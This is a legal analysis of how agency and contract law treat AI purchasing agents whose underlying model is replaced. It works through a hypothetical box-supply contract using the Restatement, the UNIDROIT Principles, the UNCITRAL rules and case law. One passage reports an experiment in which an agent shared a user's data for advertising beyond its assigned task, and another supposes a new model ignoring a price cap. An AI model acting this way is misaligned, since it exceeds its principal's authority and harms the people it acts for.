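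Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. Someone who used a program could therefore escape a rule that would apply to a person doing the same thing. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and that it judge the people behind the program by objective standards such as reasonable care. Contract law largely does this already, since it measures a party's intention by what a reasonable person would have understood. Ayres and Balkin conclude that a principal whose AI agent makes a contract cannot object that it did not know what the agent was doing. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. The same reasoning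 would apply to replacing one model with another.

Ayres and Balkin nevertheless regard humans and companies as the real parties, as do Gervais and Nay (2026) in *The Phantom Agent*. Gervais and Nay separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct, and treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law can attribute to human principals. DeMott thinks this kind of selective borrowing from agency law risks "unmooring legal terminology" from the detailed rules that give it meaning. Her worry has some force, because agency law between human beings relies heavily on the agent's duty of loyalty, consent and ability to pay, all of which an AI agent lacks.

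Another difficulty is that several companies shape what an AI agent does. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with hidden influences such as developers, and proposes adapting it. A provider that replaces a model without telling the deployer seems a clear example of such an influence. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, the legal agent may be the company that runs the service. If an author hires a literary agency that uses AI to pitch manuscripts to publishers, the agency is the author's agent and the AI is its tool.

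*Mobley v. Workday* raises a similar possibility. A job applicant is suing Workday, which makes hiring software, under discrimination statutes that also cover an employer's "agent". Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that "agent" has its common-law meaning in the federal employment statute. The alleged agent is Workday itself, which is certainly a legal person. If a company is the agent, a new model changes only the company's equipment, and the agent that signed in March is still the same agent in December.

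### Does a new model have authority?

If the wholesaler's AI agent is a tool, the events of June and September do not affect who is bound, which is also the result under the statutes. Under DeMott's rule on malfunctions, the wholesaler's surprise at paying €0.55 is not a defence, just as surprise at a fax machine's output would not be.

If a court treated the AI as an agent, it would need to find that the AI had authority to make the December deal. Actual authority is power to bind that the principal has in fact given. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, it exists when the agent "reasonably believes" that the principal wants it to act as it does. Section 3.06 lists the ways actual authority can end, including when the principal revokes it or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. An individual agent's death also ends it. Under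 section 3.07(3), the actual authority of an agent that is not an individual ends when the agent ceases to exist, begins a process that will end its existence, or has its powers suspended.

That last rule fits companies but gives strange results for models. Suppose the wholesaler's agent used Claude Sonnet 4, and the model itself counted as the legal agent. The process that led to its retirement arguably began with Anthropic's notice on 14 April, so its authority would have ended two months before it stopped placing orders. But Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, so perhaps the model never ceased to exist and only had its powers suspended.

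The result changes if something else counts as the agent. If the agent is a single instance, its authority ends whenever a session closes, which may happen hundreds of times a day. If the agent is the whole combination of weights, instructions, memory, tools and key, the model change in June replaced one part and did not end the agent's authority. The Restatement was written for human beings and organisations, and people can tell one human being from another without a theory, so it has no test for choosing between these definitions.

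The choice matters less than it appears, because a principal can easily give authority again. Under section 3.01, a principal creates authority by communicating its wishes to the agent. The instructions go out with every request, so the successor received the wholesaler's wishes with the first request it handled. This should hold even if the provider rerouted requests without anyone at the wholesaler noticing. Similarly, a manager who leaves a note for "the buyer on duty" authorises whoever is on duty, including someone the manager has never met.

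The new model may, however, interpret the same instructions differently. Suppose the instructions are to keep boxes in stock at a sensible price. The March model might have refused €0.55, while the December model accepted it. The test in section 2.02(3), which Ayres and Balkin quote, is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would infer from the principal's communications and the circumstances. Two models with the same instructions and circumstances therefore have the same authority, even if one uses it more cautiously. If the instructions set a maximum of €0.50 and the December model ignored it, the deal was outside its actual authority, and the supplier would have to rely on apparent authority.

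### What the supplier may believe

Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, if that belief is traceable to something the principal did. Section 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor", so the person who seemed to have authority need not have been an agent.

Under section 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. If a firm dismisses its buyer and tells none of its suppliers, a supplier who takes an order from the buyer the next day may well be able to hold the firm to it, because the firm could have warned the supplier, who had no way of finding out about the dismissal.

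A change of model is even harder to see from outside. The box supplier dealt with the same account and key for nine months, and the wholesaler accepted and paid for the boxes. Even if the supplier had read about the model's retirement on the provider's website, it would have learned only that the wholesaler needed new software, and would have had no reason to think that the wholesaler no longer wanted its agent to buy boxes. The wholesaler could have ended the appearance of authority by writing to the supplier in June that the agent must not agree to new prices until someone had tested the new model. Cancelling the key would also have worked, once the supplier could see that it was no longer valid.

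The law limits what a supplier may assume about authority. DeMott describes *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a 2006 case in which a man bought out-of-service railcars for scrap using an email address at Recovery Express's domain. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The court held that an email address shows some connection with a company. It doesn't show authority to buy railcars for the company, because otherwise even a night watchman with a company email address could commit it to the same contracts as its president.

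A cryptographic key might be equally weak evidence if it shows only that a message came from the wholesaler's systems. But the box supplier also has a record of deals that the wholesaler honoured, and a contract that lets the two agents revise the price.

An older case that DeMott discusses, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), favours the supplier more clearly. Edison's company held recitals at which audiences could compare live singers with its recordings. Its agent promised the singers their fees unconditionally, although the company had authorised only fees that depended on the revenue from each recital. Even though the business was new, the company had to pay, because such a condition was unheard of for recitals and the singers had no reason to suspect it. A €0.50 limit hidden in an AI agent's instructions looks much like the condition in *Kidd*. If the agent had accepted €5 a box, though,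 the supplier should probably have asked whether something was wrong.

DeMott suggests that, although AI agents are tools, apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when a firm presents an AI agent to the outside world. In reply, Mik questions whether the doctrine fits AI agents at all, because a third party must first perceive two entities, one of which seems to speak for the other. A customer dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably sees only Amazon. In *Moffatt*, too, the tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. Customers who see only one entity have no belief about an agent's authority for the law to protect.

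Mik expects the doctrine to be even harder to apply between two AI agents, as in the box case. No person at the supplier read the acceptance of 1 December, so nobody there had any belief about it at the time. The supplier might answer that its managers formed the relevant belief when they set up their own agent to deal with the wholesaler's account, and that nothing later gave them reason to change it. That argument seems fair, but it would extend the doctrine.

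Mik's objection is persuasive as a point about agency law, but it doesn't help the wholesaler much. If the supplier saw only the wholesaler, it can claim that the wholesaler agreed to €0.55. As Mik points out, someone who treats the software as a tool doesn't need apparent authority to hold the user responsible.

### The warning in April

The two views differ more sharply on knowledge. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal has notice of facts that its agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. Lawyers call this imputation. The American Law Institute reports that a federal appeals court called the general rule "axiomatic" in a case about roof shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms on the wrapping, and the court treated homeowners as having notice of those terms because their roofers could read them.

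DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, justifies imputing an agent's knowledge to the principal on the ground that principals control their agents. Without imputation, a principal could reward agents for withholding bad news, keep the profitable deals and plead ignorance about the others.

Suppose that in April the wholesaler's first model read a warning that the supplier's boxes weaken in damp warehouses. No human at the wholesaler saw the warning, and nobody passed it on to the successor model, which took over in June. In the winter the boxes collapse in a damp warehouse, and the wholesaler wants compensation.

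If the supplier had sent the warning to the agent's account, the wholesaler would count as warned despite the later change of model. DeMott distinguishes knowledge from notification, which is a message meant to affect the legal position between the parties. A notification to an agent with actual or apparent authority to receive it generally takes effect against the principal, whether or not the agent passes it on. The warning would therefore have taken effect in April, two months before the model was retired. The tool view leads to the same answer, because the warning would have reached the wholesaler's system, as a letter reaches a firm's letterbox.

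The case is harder if nobody sent the warning. Suppose the first model found the warning in a trade association's test report while comparing suppliers. In December the supplier, which has never seen the report, states in good faith that its boxes withstand damp. The successor accepts €0.55 partly because of that statement, and the wholesaler later complains that the statement misled it. DeMott describes a similar case, in which a buyer's agent knows that a painting is a forgery. Imputing that knowledge to the buyer defeats the buyer's fraud claim against the seller, even if neither buyer nor seller knew.

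On the tool view, the wholesaler knew nothing, because a program processed the web page and no person read it. Its claim may still fail, because some rules depend on what a party should have found out. Under American sales law, for example, a buyer who wants to revoke acceptance of goods must do so within a reasonable time after it discovered the problem or should have discovered it. A report in the wholesaler's own records could start that period.

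If the AI counts as an agent, the wholesaler had notice of the report in April, and the dispute is over whether it still had notice in December. The wholesaler's best argument comes from cases on forgetting. As DeMott explains, the law does not treat a principal as knowing a fact that its agent once knew but has forgotten by the time the agent acts. In *Constant v. University of Rochester* (1889), a lawyer had dealt with a mortgage for one client and later acted for the university over the same property. The court required clear proof that he had the earlier mortgage in mind when he acted for the university, and thought he had probably forgotten it among his many similar transactions. The argument against notice is stronger for the successor model, because it had never received the report.

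But the lawyer in *Constant* learned of the mortgage while working for someone else, and DeMott notes that an agent has no duty to remember facts for a principal it does not yet represent. The first model was already buying boxes for the wholesaler when it read the report. DeMott also thinks imputation matters at least as much for organisations as for individuals, because their managers could otherwise keep bad facts from the people who negotiate. If a human buyer had read the report in April and resigned in June, the new buyer's ignorance would be a weak excuse for the firm. It would be worse to let a change of model end the firm's notice, because a deployer could then choose when to lose it. The better view seems to be that the wholesaler still has notice in December, although no court appears to have decided the point for AI.

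The supplier would also need to prove what the first model read. DeMott prefers a presumption that an agent remembers what it learned recently, since agents find it convenient to forget bad news, but eight months may be too long for that presumption to help. Software may leave better evidence, although Mik warns that courts developed imputation for knowledge in human brains, and that knowledge in a model's weights is difficult to extract. The test report was in the text the model received that day, and perhaps in the agent's memory and the wholesaler's logs, which someone can search. It was never in the weights, because ordinary use doesn't change them.

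Mik's concern applies more strongly to facts that a model learned in training. Suppose the first model's training data included an old article about these boxes. American courts mostly disregard how an agent learned a fact, on the principle that "the mind of the agent cannot be divided into compartments". English courts have been more restrictive. In an 1884 case, a company secretary learned of a claim on some of the company's shares when a solicitor read out a relative's will on the day of the funeral. The court refused to treat the company as having notice, because the secretary was not there on company business.

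Training looks more like the funeral than the wholesaler's business. Under the American approach, everything material in a model's training data might count as the deployer's knowledge, and that knowledge would change with each new model, even if nobody had read any of the data. This is a good reason to limit imputation to what an AI agent encounters while working for the deployer.

A handover may also be partial. Suppose the successor received a note that read "test report, problem with damp" but never opened the report. DeMott gives the example of an estate agent who notices small piles of sawdust around a house, recognises them as a sign of termites and looks no further. The agent has reason to know about the termites, so the seller does too. The note would probably give the successor, and so its principal, reason to know about the damp. The rule may go further for international contracts.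 Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal* (2020), from a collection of principles of transnational commercial law, covers facts that an agent "ought to have known".

Knowledge doesn't pass from principal to agent in the same way, but a deployer cannot take advantage of that by withholding information from a new model. Suppose the wholesaler's managers plan to close a warehouse and halve their orders. They leave this out of the successor model's notes, expecting the model to assure the supplier that orders will stay the same, and it does. DeMott would hold a principal liable for misleading someone through an agent who did not know the truth, and compares this to handing over a catalogue the principal knows is wrong. The comparison applies equally if the AI is a tool rather than an agent.

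## Does the contract survive a change of model?

The contract generally survives a change of model, because the party to it is the wholesaler, not the software the wholesaler used to sign. After June the wholesaler must still pay for 10,000 boxes a month, and the supplier must still deliver them. The promise of 1 March had to be attributed to the wholesaler only once, in March, and later changes to the model don't undo that. The new price of €0.55, however, rests on a new act by different software, so it binds the wholesaler only if that act is also attributable to the wholesaler.

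No court appears to have ruled on either point for a language-model agent, so the answer is an inference from general contract law. National laws differ in detail, but the Principles of International Commercial Contracts set out rules that many of them share. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute, wrote the Principles for parties to adopt and for courts and arbitrators to consult, not as legislation. Under article 1.3, the parties to a valid contract can change or end it only under its own terms, by agreement, or on a ground found elsewhere in the Principles. A change in one party's equipment is not such a ground.

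### The officer who leaves

If a human purchasing officer had signed for the wholesaler on 1 March and left the firm in June, the contract would still bind the wholesaler. Under article 2.2.3 of the Principles, an agent who acts openly and within her authority creates legal relations between her principal and the third party, but not between herself and the third party. The officer was never a party to the contract, so her departure doesn't change who is bound. The tool view gives the same result, since a firm that scraps its fax machine remains a party to the contracts it sent through it.

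The comparison works for the March promise but less well for what comes afterwards. Under article 2.2.10, an agent whose authority has ended may still do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal. A former officer who remembers that a cancellation deadline falls tomorrow can send the notice, but a retired model only returns an error. Until someone connects a successor, nobody is attending to the wholesaler's duties.

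A firm also normally chooses its new officer, who then introduces herself to the suppliers. *AI Agents are not ready* lists companies that shape an AI agent's behaviour, and several of them could in effect replace the officer while the supplier still saw the same account. A human agent who exceeds her authority may also owe the third party damages under article 2.2.6, but software has no assets to pay them.

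### From the first delivery to the last

Between June and November the successor orders deliveries and pays €4,000 a month, none of which needs a new agreement. Under article 9.2.6 of the Principles, a party may even have another company perform an obligation for it without the other side's consent, unless the obligation is essentially personal. The party remains liable if that company fails to perform. Paying for cardboard is not personal, so switching programs can hardly matter.

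The wholesaler could also end up bound to the higher price at this stage without any acceptance. Suppose the supplier invoices €5,500 in December and the agent pays. One such payment looks like an error, and the wholesaler could probably reclaim the extra €1,500. After six such payments, the supplier would argue that the wholesaler had agreed by its conduct. It might add that it had relied on the higher price, because article 1.8 stops a party from going back on an understanding that it caused and that the other side reasonably relied on to its detriment. A successor that checks invoices less carefully than its predecessor can therefore leave the wholesaler with a higher price without any bargaining.

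In the example, though, the agents used the revision clause. The wholesaler might argue that "the two agents" in that clause meant the systems that existed on 1 March. Under article 4.1, a court looks for the parties' common intention and, failing that, for the meaning that reasonable people in their position would give the words. Under article 4.5, it prefers a reading that gives every term some effect. If the clause covered only the March models, it would have stopped applying in June, with about 20 months left on the contract. Firms that sign for 24 months, using software that seldom lasts that long, most likely meant whichever agents they had when they made a revision.

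The acceptance of 1 December must then be attributed separately. The wholesaler was still using the agent to buy boxes, so the act is the wholesaler's under section 9 of the uniform act and article 7(2) of the model law, for the same reasons as in March. The wholesaler owes €0.55 unless the contract limited what the agents could agree or the wholesaler has a ground such as mistake.

The American law firm FBT Gibbons points out in *Contracting by Agent* that an agent may complete a deal long after the user delegated the task, under materially different conditions, and that it isn't obvious which moment should count. The firm expects courts to apply familiar doctrine and doubts they will want special rules for AI. It also thinks that the more discretion an agent has, the harder it is to treat the result as something the principal agreed to. The wholesaler could use that argument if the clause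 allowed any price. But it signed a contract that gave the agents this discretion, and it kept its agent connected, so I doubt the argument would succeed on its own between two businesses.

Without a revision clause the result would probably be the same, because article 3.1.2 lets parties modify a contract by mere agreement. Some national laws require more than agreement. English law, for example, traditionally requires something in return for a promise to pay more for the same goods, though American sales law does not. A clause that allows changes "only in writing" would not stop the agents from modifying the contract, because their messages meet article 1.11's definition of writing as any mode of communication that preserves a record and can be reproduced in tangible form.

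If the contract renews automatically unless someone objects, the wholesaler agreed to that in March, and the risk is that the successor model never objects. The contract would then renew at the price in force, which is €0.55 if the December revision stands. If renewal requires a new agreement, the agent's acceptance must again be attributed to the wholesaler, and another 24 months at €0.55 would commit the wholesaler to €132,000.

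The successor can also end the contract, use agreed remedies or start an agreed dispute procedure. UNCITRAL counts all of these as actions under its model law. If the December agent sent a termination notice without grounds, the wholesaler would be the party refusing to perform. Two agents could cancel the old contract by agreement and sign a new one at €0.55, and a clause that restricted only price changes would not prevent this.

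The supplier can't terminate just because the wholesaler has a new model. Termination under article 7.3.1 of the Principles requires a fundamental failure to perform. Under article 7.3.4, a party that reasonably expects such a failure may demand assurance and withhold its own performance in the meantime. Learning that the model had changed would not justify that expectation, though it might be reasonable if the supplier learned that the new model had stopped paying other suppliers.

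### Contracts tied to a model, a person or a key

Parties may agree on a particular system or software product, as UNCITRAL's guide confirms. Suppose the box contract contained the sentence "each party's agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4". Anthropic retired that model on 15 June 2026. The effect depends on what the parties meant. If they were only describing their software, the change of model has no legal effect. If they were making a promise, the wholesaler has been in breach since June, but the contract continues and the supplier would have to show a loss to recover more than a token sum. If they meant that only Sonnet 4 could agree new terms, the price stays at €0.40.

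Article 5.3.1 would also have allowed them to make it a condition that the contract would end if the model became unavailable. A court would probably want clearer wording before ending a 24-month contract after 15 weeks. Under article 5.3.3, a party that brings about the condition in bad faith can't rely on it, so the wholesaler could not get out of a bad bargain by switching models itself.

A contract can also rely on a model to set the price. If the price were whatever Sonnet 4 calculated from a cardboard index, that figure would be unavailable after June. Under Article 5.1.7, the nearest equivalent replaces a pricing factor that ceases to exist. The provider's next model is an obvious candidate, but versions differ enough that the parties could well dispute whether it is the nearest equivalent.

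A requirement that a manager approve every price change doesn't depend on the model, and the agents' deal of 1 December would not meet it. Article 2.1.18 upholds clauses that require a particular form for changes, but a party can lose that protection through conduct on which the other side reasonably relied. The Principles do not settle whether an agent's conduct would be enough. If paying a few invoices at €5,500 counted, software could undo a clause meant to keep people in charge. A court should probably look for some act or knowledge by a person at the wholesaler.

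The parties may agree to attribute messages by key or by model version. If their procedure relies on a listed key, the acceptance of 1 December counts, whatever model produced it. If only messages from a listed version count, the 1 December acceptance does not. The supplier might reply that the procedure doesn't cover the new version, so article 7(2) of the model law applies instead. But by writing "only", the parties evidently meant to exclude other versions. The March promise remains valid on either reading.

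### A successor that performs badly

Suppose the fine-tuned agent pays three weeks late and orders 1,000 boxes instead of 10,000. The wholesaler promised specific results, so under article 5.1.4 of the Principles it must achieve them, and the reason for the failure doesn't matter. Other duties require only best efforts, meaning the efforts a reasonable person of the same kind would make. If the wholesaler had promised its best efforts to forecast demand, using an untested model for the forecasts might itself be a breach.

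The wholesaler can often fix the problem by having an employee pay at once and correct the order. The supplier can claim interest and compensation, but it can terminate the contract only if the failure is fundamental. Under Article 7.3.1, that depends partly on whether the failure was intentional or reckless, and whether it gives the supplier reason to doubt future performance. If the wholesaler knows its new model isn't paying and leaves it running, the supplier can argue both points.

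### Retirement as an excuse

A party whose agent stops working may plead force majeure, an excuse for failures caused by outside events. Article 7.1.7 of the Principles requires an impediment beyond the party's control that it could not reasonably have taken into account when it made the contract, and whose consequences it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome. Article 79 of the CISG, the UN convention on international sales of goods, has almost the same test, and so do the Principles of European Contract Law, according to Trans-Lex.

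The wholesaler meets the first requirement, since the provider decides when to retire a model, but it fails the others. The retirement date was not public in March, but any business could have expected the model to be retired within 24 months. The 60 days' notice gave the wholesaler time to connect another model, and an employee could have sent the orders by email.

Article 79, as reproduced in CISG-online's *Art. 79 CISG*, is stricter when the failure is by a third person whom the party engaged to perform the contract. Both the party and the third person must then meet the test. A model provider is probably not such a person, because it supplies a tool and has not taken on the job of buying boxes. If it were, the wholesaler's position would be worse, because the provider could hardly claim that its own decision to retire a model was beyond its control.

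The excuse is more plausible when a provider withdraws a model overnight for safety or legal reasons and a payment falls due the next morning. Even then, the excuse would last only as long as a reasonable firm needs to find another way to pay, and the wholesaler would have to tell the supplier what had happened. The wholesaler would still owe interest on the late payment under article 7.4.9.

Common-law excuses are no easier to use. In English law, frustration ends a contract when an event makes performance radically different from what the parties undertook. American sales law excuses a seller when an event that both sides assumed would not happen makes performance impracticable. Having to pay for boxes through another program meets neither test. A firm that had promised two years of reports written by one named model would have a better case, because it could not supply them once the model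 was retired. It would still have to explain why it made a two-year promise that depended on a product with a shorter life.

Hardship is a related argument, for cases where performance is possible but has become far more expensive. Article 6.2.2 requires events that fundamentally alter the balance of the contract, are beyond the party's control and were not reasonably foreseeable. The party can then request renegotiation and, if that fails, ask a court to adapt or end the contract. The CISG Advisory Council, a group of scholars that publishes opinions on the convention, accepts hardship as a possible exemption under article 79. A successor model that costs three times as much to run wouldn't qualify, because it would add little to the cost of performing a €96,000 contract. The rise to €0.55 doesn't qualify either, because the wholesaler's own agent agreed to it.

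### When the deployer is sold, dies or closes

In all these cases the software changed and the deployer stayed the same. The deployer can also change while the weights, memory and key stay the same.

If an investor buys the wholesaler's shares, the wholesaler is still the same company, so nothing needs to be done. If the wholesaler wants to hand the contract to another firm, article 9.3.3 requires the supplier's consent, which the supplier may give in advance. The wholesaler also remains liable alongside the new firm unless the supplier releases it. Common-law lawyers call the complete replacement of one party, with everyone's agreement, a novation. Many countries have special rules for the sale of a whole business, which the Principles leave in place.

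Selling an agent's account does not transfer the contracts the agent has made. Suppose the wholesaler sells its agent, with its instructions, memory and key, to a rival. The wholesaler still owes for the boxes it ordered. Under article 7(2), new orders are the rival's, because the rival now uses the agent. But the supplier sees the same key as before and may be able to hold the wholesaler to those orders through lingering apparent authority. Anyone selling an agent should cancel the key and tell their suppliers before the handover.

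The wholesaler's death is a harder case. If the wholesaler is a sole trader who dies in October, the March promise generally binds the estate, because an order for boxes does not depend on who the buyer is. But the agent may keep running for weeks after the death, and on 1 December it accepts €0.55. Two lines of American law lead to different results. Under the Restatement of Agency, a principal's death ends an agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it, which would favour the supplier if an AI agent counted as an agent. On the tool view, the acceptance would have to be the wholesaler's own act, and the law of offer and acceptance does not usually allow a contract to be made on behalf of someone who has already died. If an executor knew about the agent and left it running, article 7(2) offers a simpler answer, because the executor was then the person using it.

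A dissolved company raises much the same difficulty. A Delaware corporation, for example, continues to exist for three years after dissolution to settle its debts and defend lawsuits, but not to carry on its business. Paying for boxes already ordered fits those purposes. Agreeing a new price for another 15 months of deliveries probably does not, and the supplier would try to hold liable whichever director or liquidator had kept the agent running. No court seems to have considered a case about an AI agent that continued to operate after its deployer ceased to exist.

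### The European Law Institute's draft terms

Parties can settle many of these points in advance. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars that drafts model rules, is working with UNCITRAL on terms they can copy. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is the current text for business contracts. It is version 7, dated 28 May 2026, a working draft that the Institute's governing bodies have not approved. The project runs until March 2027, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. The European Union is also working on its own model terms. An expert group began helping in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* still lists the terms as forthcoming.

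The draft's basic attribution rule resembles article 7(2). A party that uses an "eligible" automated system bears the legal effects of what the system does in its place, including modifications, terminations and notices. The parties also promise not to contest an action solely because no authorised human supervised it.

The effect of a change of model depends mainly on which systems the contract treats as "eligible". The parties can list particular systems in an annex, set technical specifications or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. If they allow any suitable system, the successor almost certainly qualifies. If they use a list, the result depends on how it describes the agent. An entry for "the wholesaler's purchasing agent" would still cover the agent in December, but an entry for "an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4" would not cover it after the change of model.

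Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer three options for when a party uses an ineligible system. Under option A, the terms don't cover the system's actions, so the general law decides whether €0.55 binds the wholesaler. Option B makes the wholesaler liable for breach but leaves open whether the new price holds. Under option C, the wholesaler bears the effects of the deal and must also compensate the supplier for any loss this causes. The parties may add that the wholesaler can't object to the outcome as unexpected. Option C suits a change of model best, because a deployer then gains nothing by running software it had agreed not to use.

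For eligible systems, the parties can exclude "unexpected outcomes" from attribution. The draft has three definitions of that phrase: an outcome outside limits in the contract, one the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one outside limits the user set. The choice of definition matters if the wholesaler's €0.50 maximum appeared only in its agent's instructions, because €0.55 would then be unexpected under the third definition even though the supplier could not see the limit.

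The parties must then choose the consequence. They can agree that the user is not bound, that the user must object promptly so that both sides can review the action, or that the user must give prompt notice either rejecting or accepting it. In the strictest version, a user that fails to give prompt notice is bound. This version best protects a supplier, which would otherwise keep delivering boxes without knowing the price. The Institute's 2025 rules for consumers go further in the user's favour. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* explains that they limit attribution when a digital assistant departs from reasonable expectations, whereas a business gets this protection under the draft only if its contract includes it.

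The draft has no term on changing a model, which is a considerable gap for framework agreements meant to last for years. It does not require a party to announce a new version, suspend an agent's powers until someone has tested it, or provide for the retirement of a listed system. A comment mentions "unanticipated adaptation" as a cause of unexpected actions, but that describes a system that keeps learning in use, not one whose provider replaces it. The closest thing to a duty to retest is a term requiring each party to ensure that its system's settings match the contract. Under that term, the wholesaler would have to check its settings again in June, and might find that one it relied on no longer existed.

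### Clauses that would settle the box case

Unless a clause requires notice, the supplier generally has no right to be told about a new model. UNCITRAL considered a duty to disclose information about automated systems and left the matter to other laws and to the parties. The clauses below are plain-language illustrations, not tested legal drafting.

| Clause | Effect in the box case |
|---|---|
| Each company is bound by its agent's acts under this contract, whichever model the agent uses. | The changes of June and September are no defence to the December price. |
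| The agents may raise or lower the original price by at most 10 per cent in total. Any larger change, or a replacement contract, needs the signature of a named manager at each company. | The agents can go no higher than €0.44, so €0.55 has no effect without the managers. |
| A new price takes effect only when both agents have signed the same dated text with the keys listed in the annex. Paying an invoice does not change the price. | The parties know which act counts, and a careless payment does not raise the price. |
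| A company that learns of a change to its agent's model, including fine-tuning, tells the other within five working days. | The supplier hears about both changes. |
| After such a change, the agent may order and pay, but neither side may rely on new terms it agrees until its company confirms that it has tested the new version. | If the wholesaler never confirmed the September version, the price stays at €0.40. |
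| The retirement of a model excuses no delay. Each company names a person who takes over if its agent stops. | Orders and payments continue in June. |
| If a company is sold, closes or loses its owner, its agent may agree nothing new until the successor confirms the agent's powers in writing. | An agent without a deployer cannot change the price. |

The price limit protects the wholesaler most, because it applies even if nobody knows which model was running. With a limit of €0.44, the wholesaler would pay at most €6,000 more over the remaining 15 months, instead of €22,500. FBT Gibbons likewise advises companies to set explicit limits on an agent's discretion, to choose one event as the act of assent, and to keep the terms as they stood at that moment.

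The notice clause is weaker, since a wholesaler can report only the changes it knows about. The wholesaler therefore needs matching promises from its own software suppliers. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) suggests adapting these from the terms companies use when they outsource work to people. The testing clause also needs a deadline. Otherwise a wholesaler could delay confirming its new version, watch the price of cardboard, and confirm only if the agent's latest deal turned out well.

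## Can a party escape what the changed agent agreed?

A deployer can rarely escape a deal just because its agent's new model bargained worse than the old one would have. It has a much better chance if the price is so unusual that the other side must have realized something had gone wrong. Under the UN model law, an agent's action can still be attributed to the deployer even if the deployer didn't expect it, so the deployer has to rely on other rules, such as those on mistake, or on the model law's optional article 8.

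The December deal could have gone two ways. In one version, the wholesaler's agent accepts €0.55 a box, as before. In the other, it accepts €5.50, as if someone had misplaced a decimal point. That is nearly 14 times the March price, and would raise the monthly bill from €4,000 to €55,000. Over the remaining 15 months, the wholesaler would pay €765,000 more than it had planned. We assume that the March model would have refused both prices.

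### Article 8 of the model law

UNCITRAL put article 8 in square brackets, so a state can enact the rest of the law without it. During the drafting, some participants thought existing contract law could deal with surprises and a special rule might interfere with that law. Others thought some countries would find such a rule useful.

Under the article, a business generally bears the risk of what its automated system does. However, the other party may not rely on the system's action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the business did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude this exception.

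The wholesaler doesn't need to find a bug, because article 8 also covers systems that work as designed and still produce something surprising. But neither condition compares the new model with the old one. The March model's caution is at most evidence of what the wholesaler could expect, and weak evidence by December. A court considers what the user could reasonably have expected when the system acted, under paragraph 81 of the guide. By 1 December the wholesaler had used a different model for more than five months and had fine-tuned it in September, so it can't rely on what it knew in March.

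The deal at €0.55 meets neither condition. The contract allowed the agents to revise the price, cardboard prices change, and anyone who delegates bargaining can expect a poor result now and then. The supplier saw a buyer accept a rise of 37.5 per cent. Suppliers ask for rises like that when their own costs go up, so the acceptance gave the supplier no reason to think that the buyer's managers would be astonished.

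The deal at €5.50 probably meets both. A wholesaler has no sensible reason to pay €5.50 for a box it has been getting for €0.40, and the supplier knows this because it has been selling the wholesaler those boxes since March. The supplier could not rely on the new price, so the price would stay at €0.40, even if the agents were supposed to reach €0.55. The answer could change if the order had changed too. Under the guide, courts should consider the nature of the contract and the usual practice in the trade, and €5.50 might be ordinary for a heavy crate made to measure.

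The first condition could become harder to meet as people learn how agents misbehave. The software company TinyFish's newsletter describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also agreed to share the user's data for advertising, because it concluded that this was required. Someone who knows of such results can hardly claim that an agent's mistakes are unforeseeable. But if that were enough to defeat the defence, article 8 would have almost no effect. The more sensible test is whether the user could have expected the kind of act the agent performed.

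### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Most courts will not have article 8 to apply, so they will have to use the ordinary law of mistake. The leading judgment on a contract made through two programs at an absurd price is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98 per cent of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that placed those offers. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers. Six days later, almost no offers were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

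That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written a program that defaulted to 10 bitcoin for one ether when it found too few offers to calculate a price. That was about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. Four of the five judges rejected this, partly because the mistake did not concern a term of the contract. At common law, one side's mistake makes a contract void only if it concerns a term and the other side knows of it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer had bought new oats believing they were old. To escape the contract, he had to show that the farmer knew he thought the farmer was promising old oats. Quoine's customers had assumed that the exchange would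 work properly, which the majority considered a mistake about the circumstances of the trades, not about their price.

The majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, and no human knew of the trades as they happened. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known when he wrote the program that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he meant to profit from that. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. On those findings the defence failed, and Quoine had broken its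 contract by cancelling the trades.

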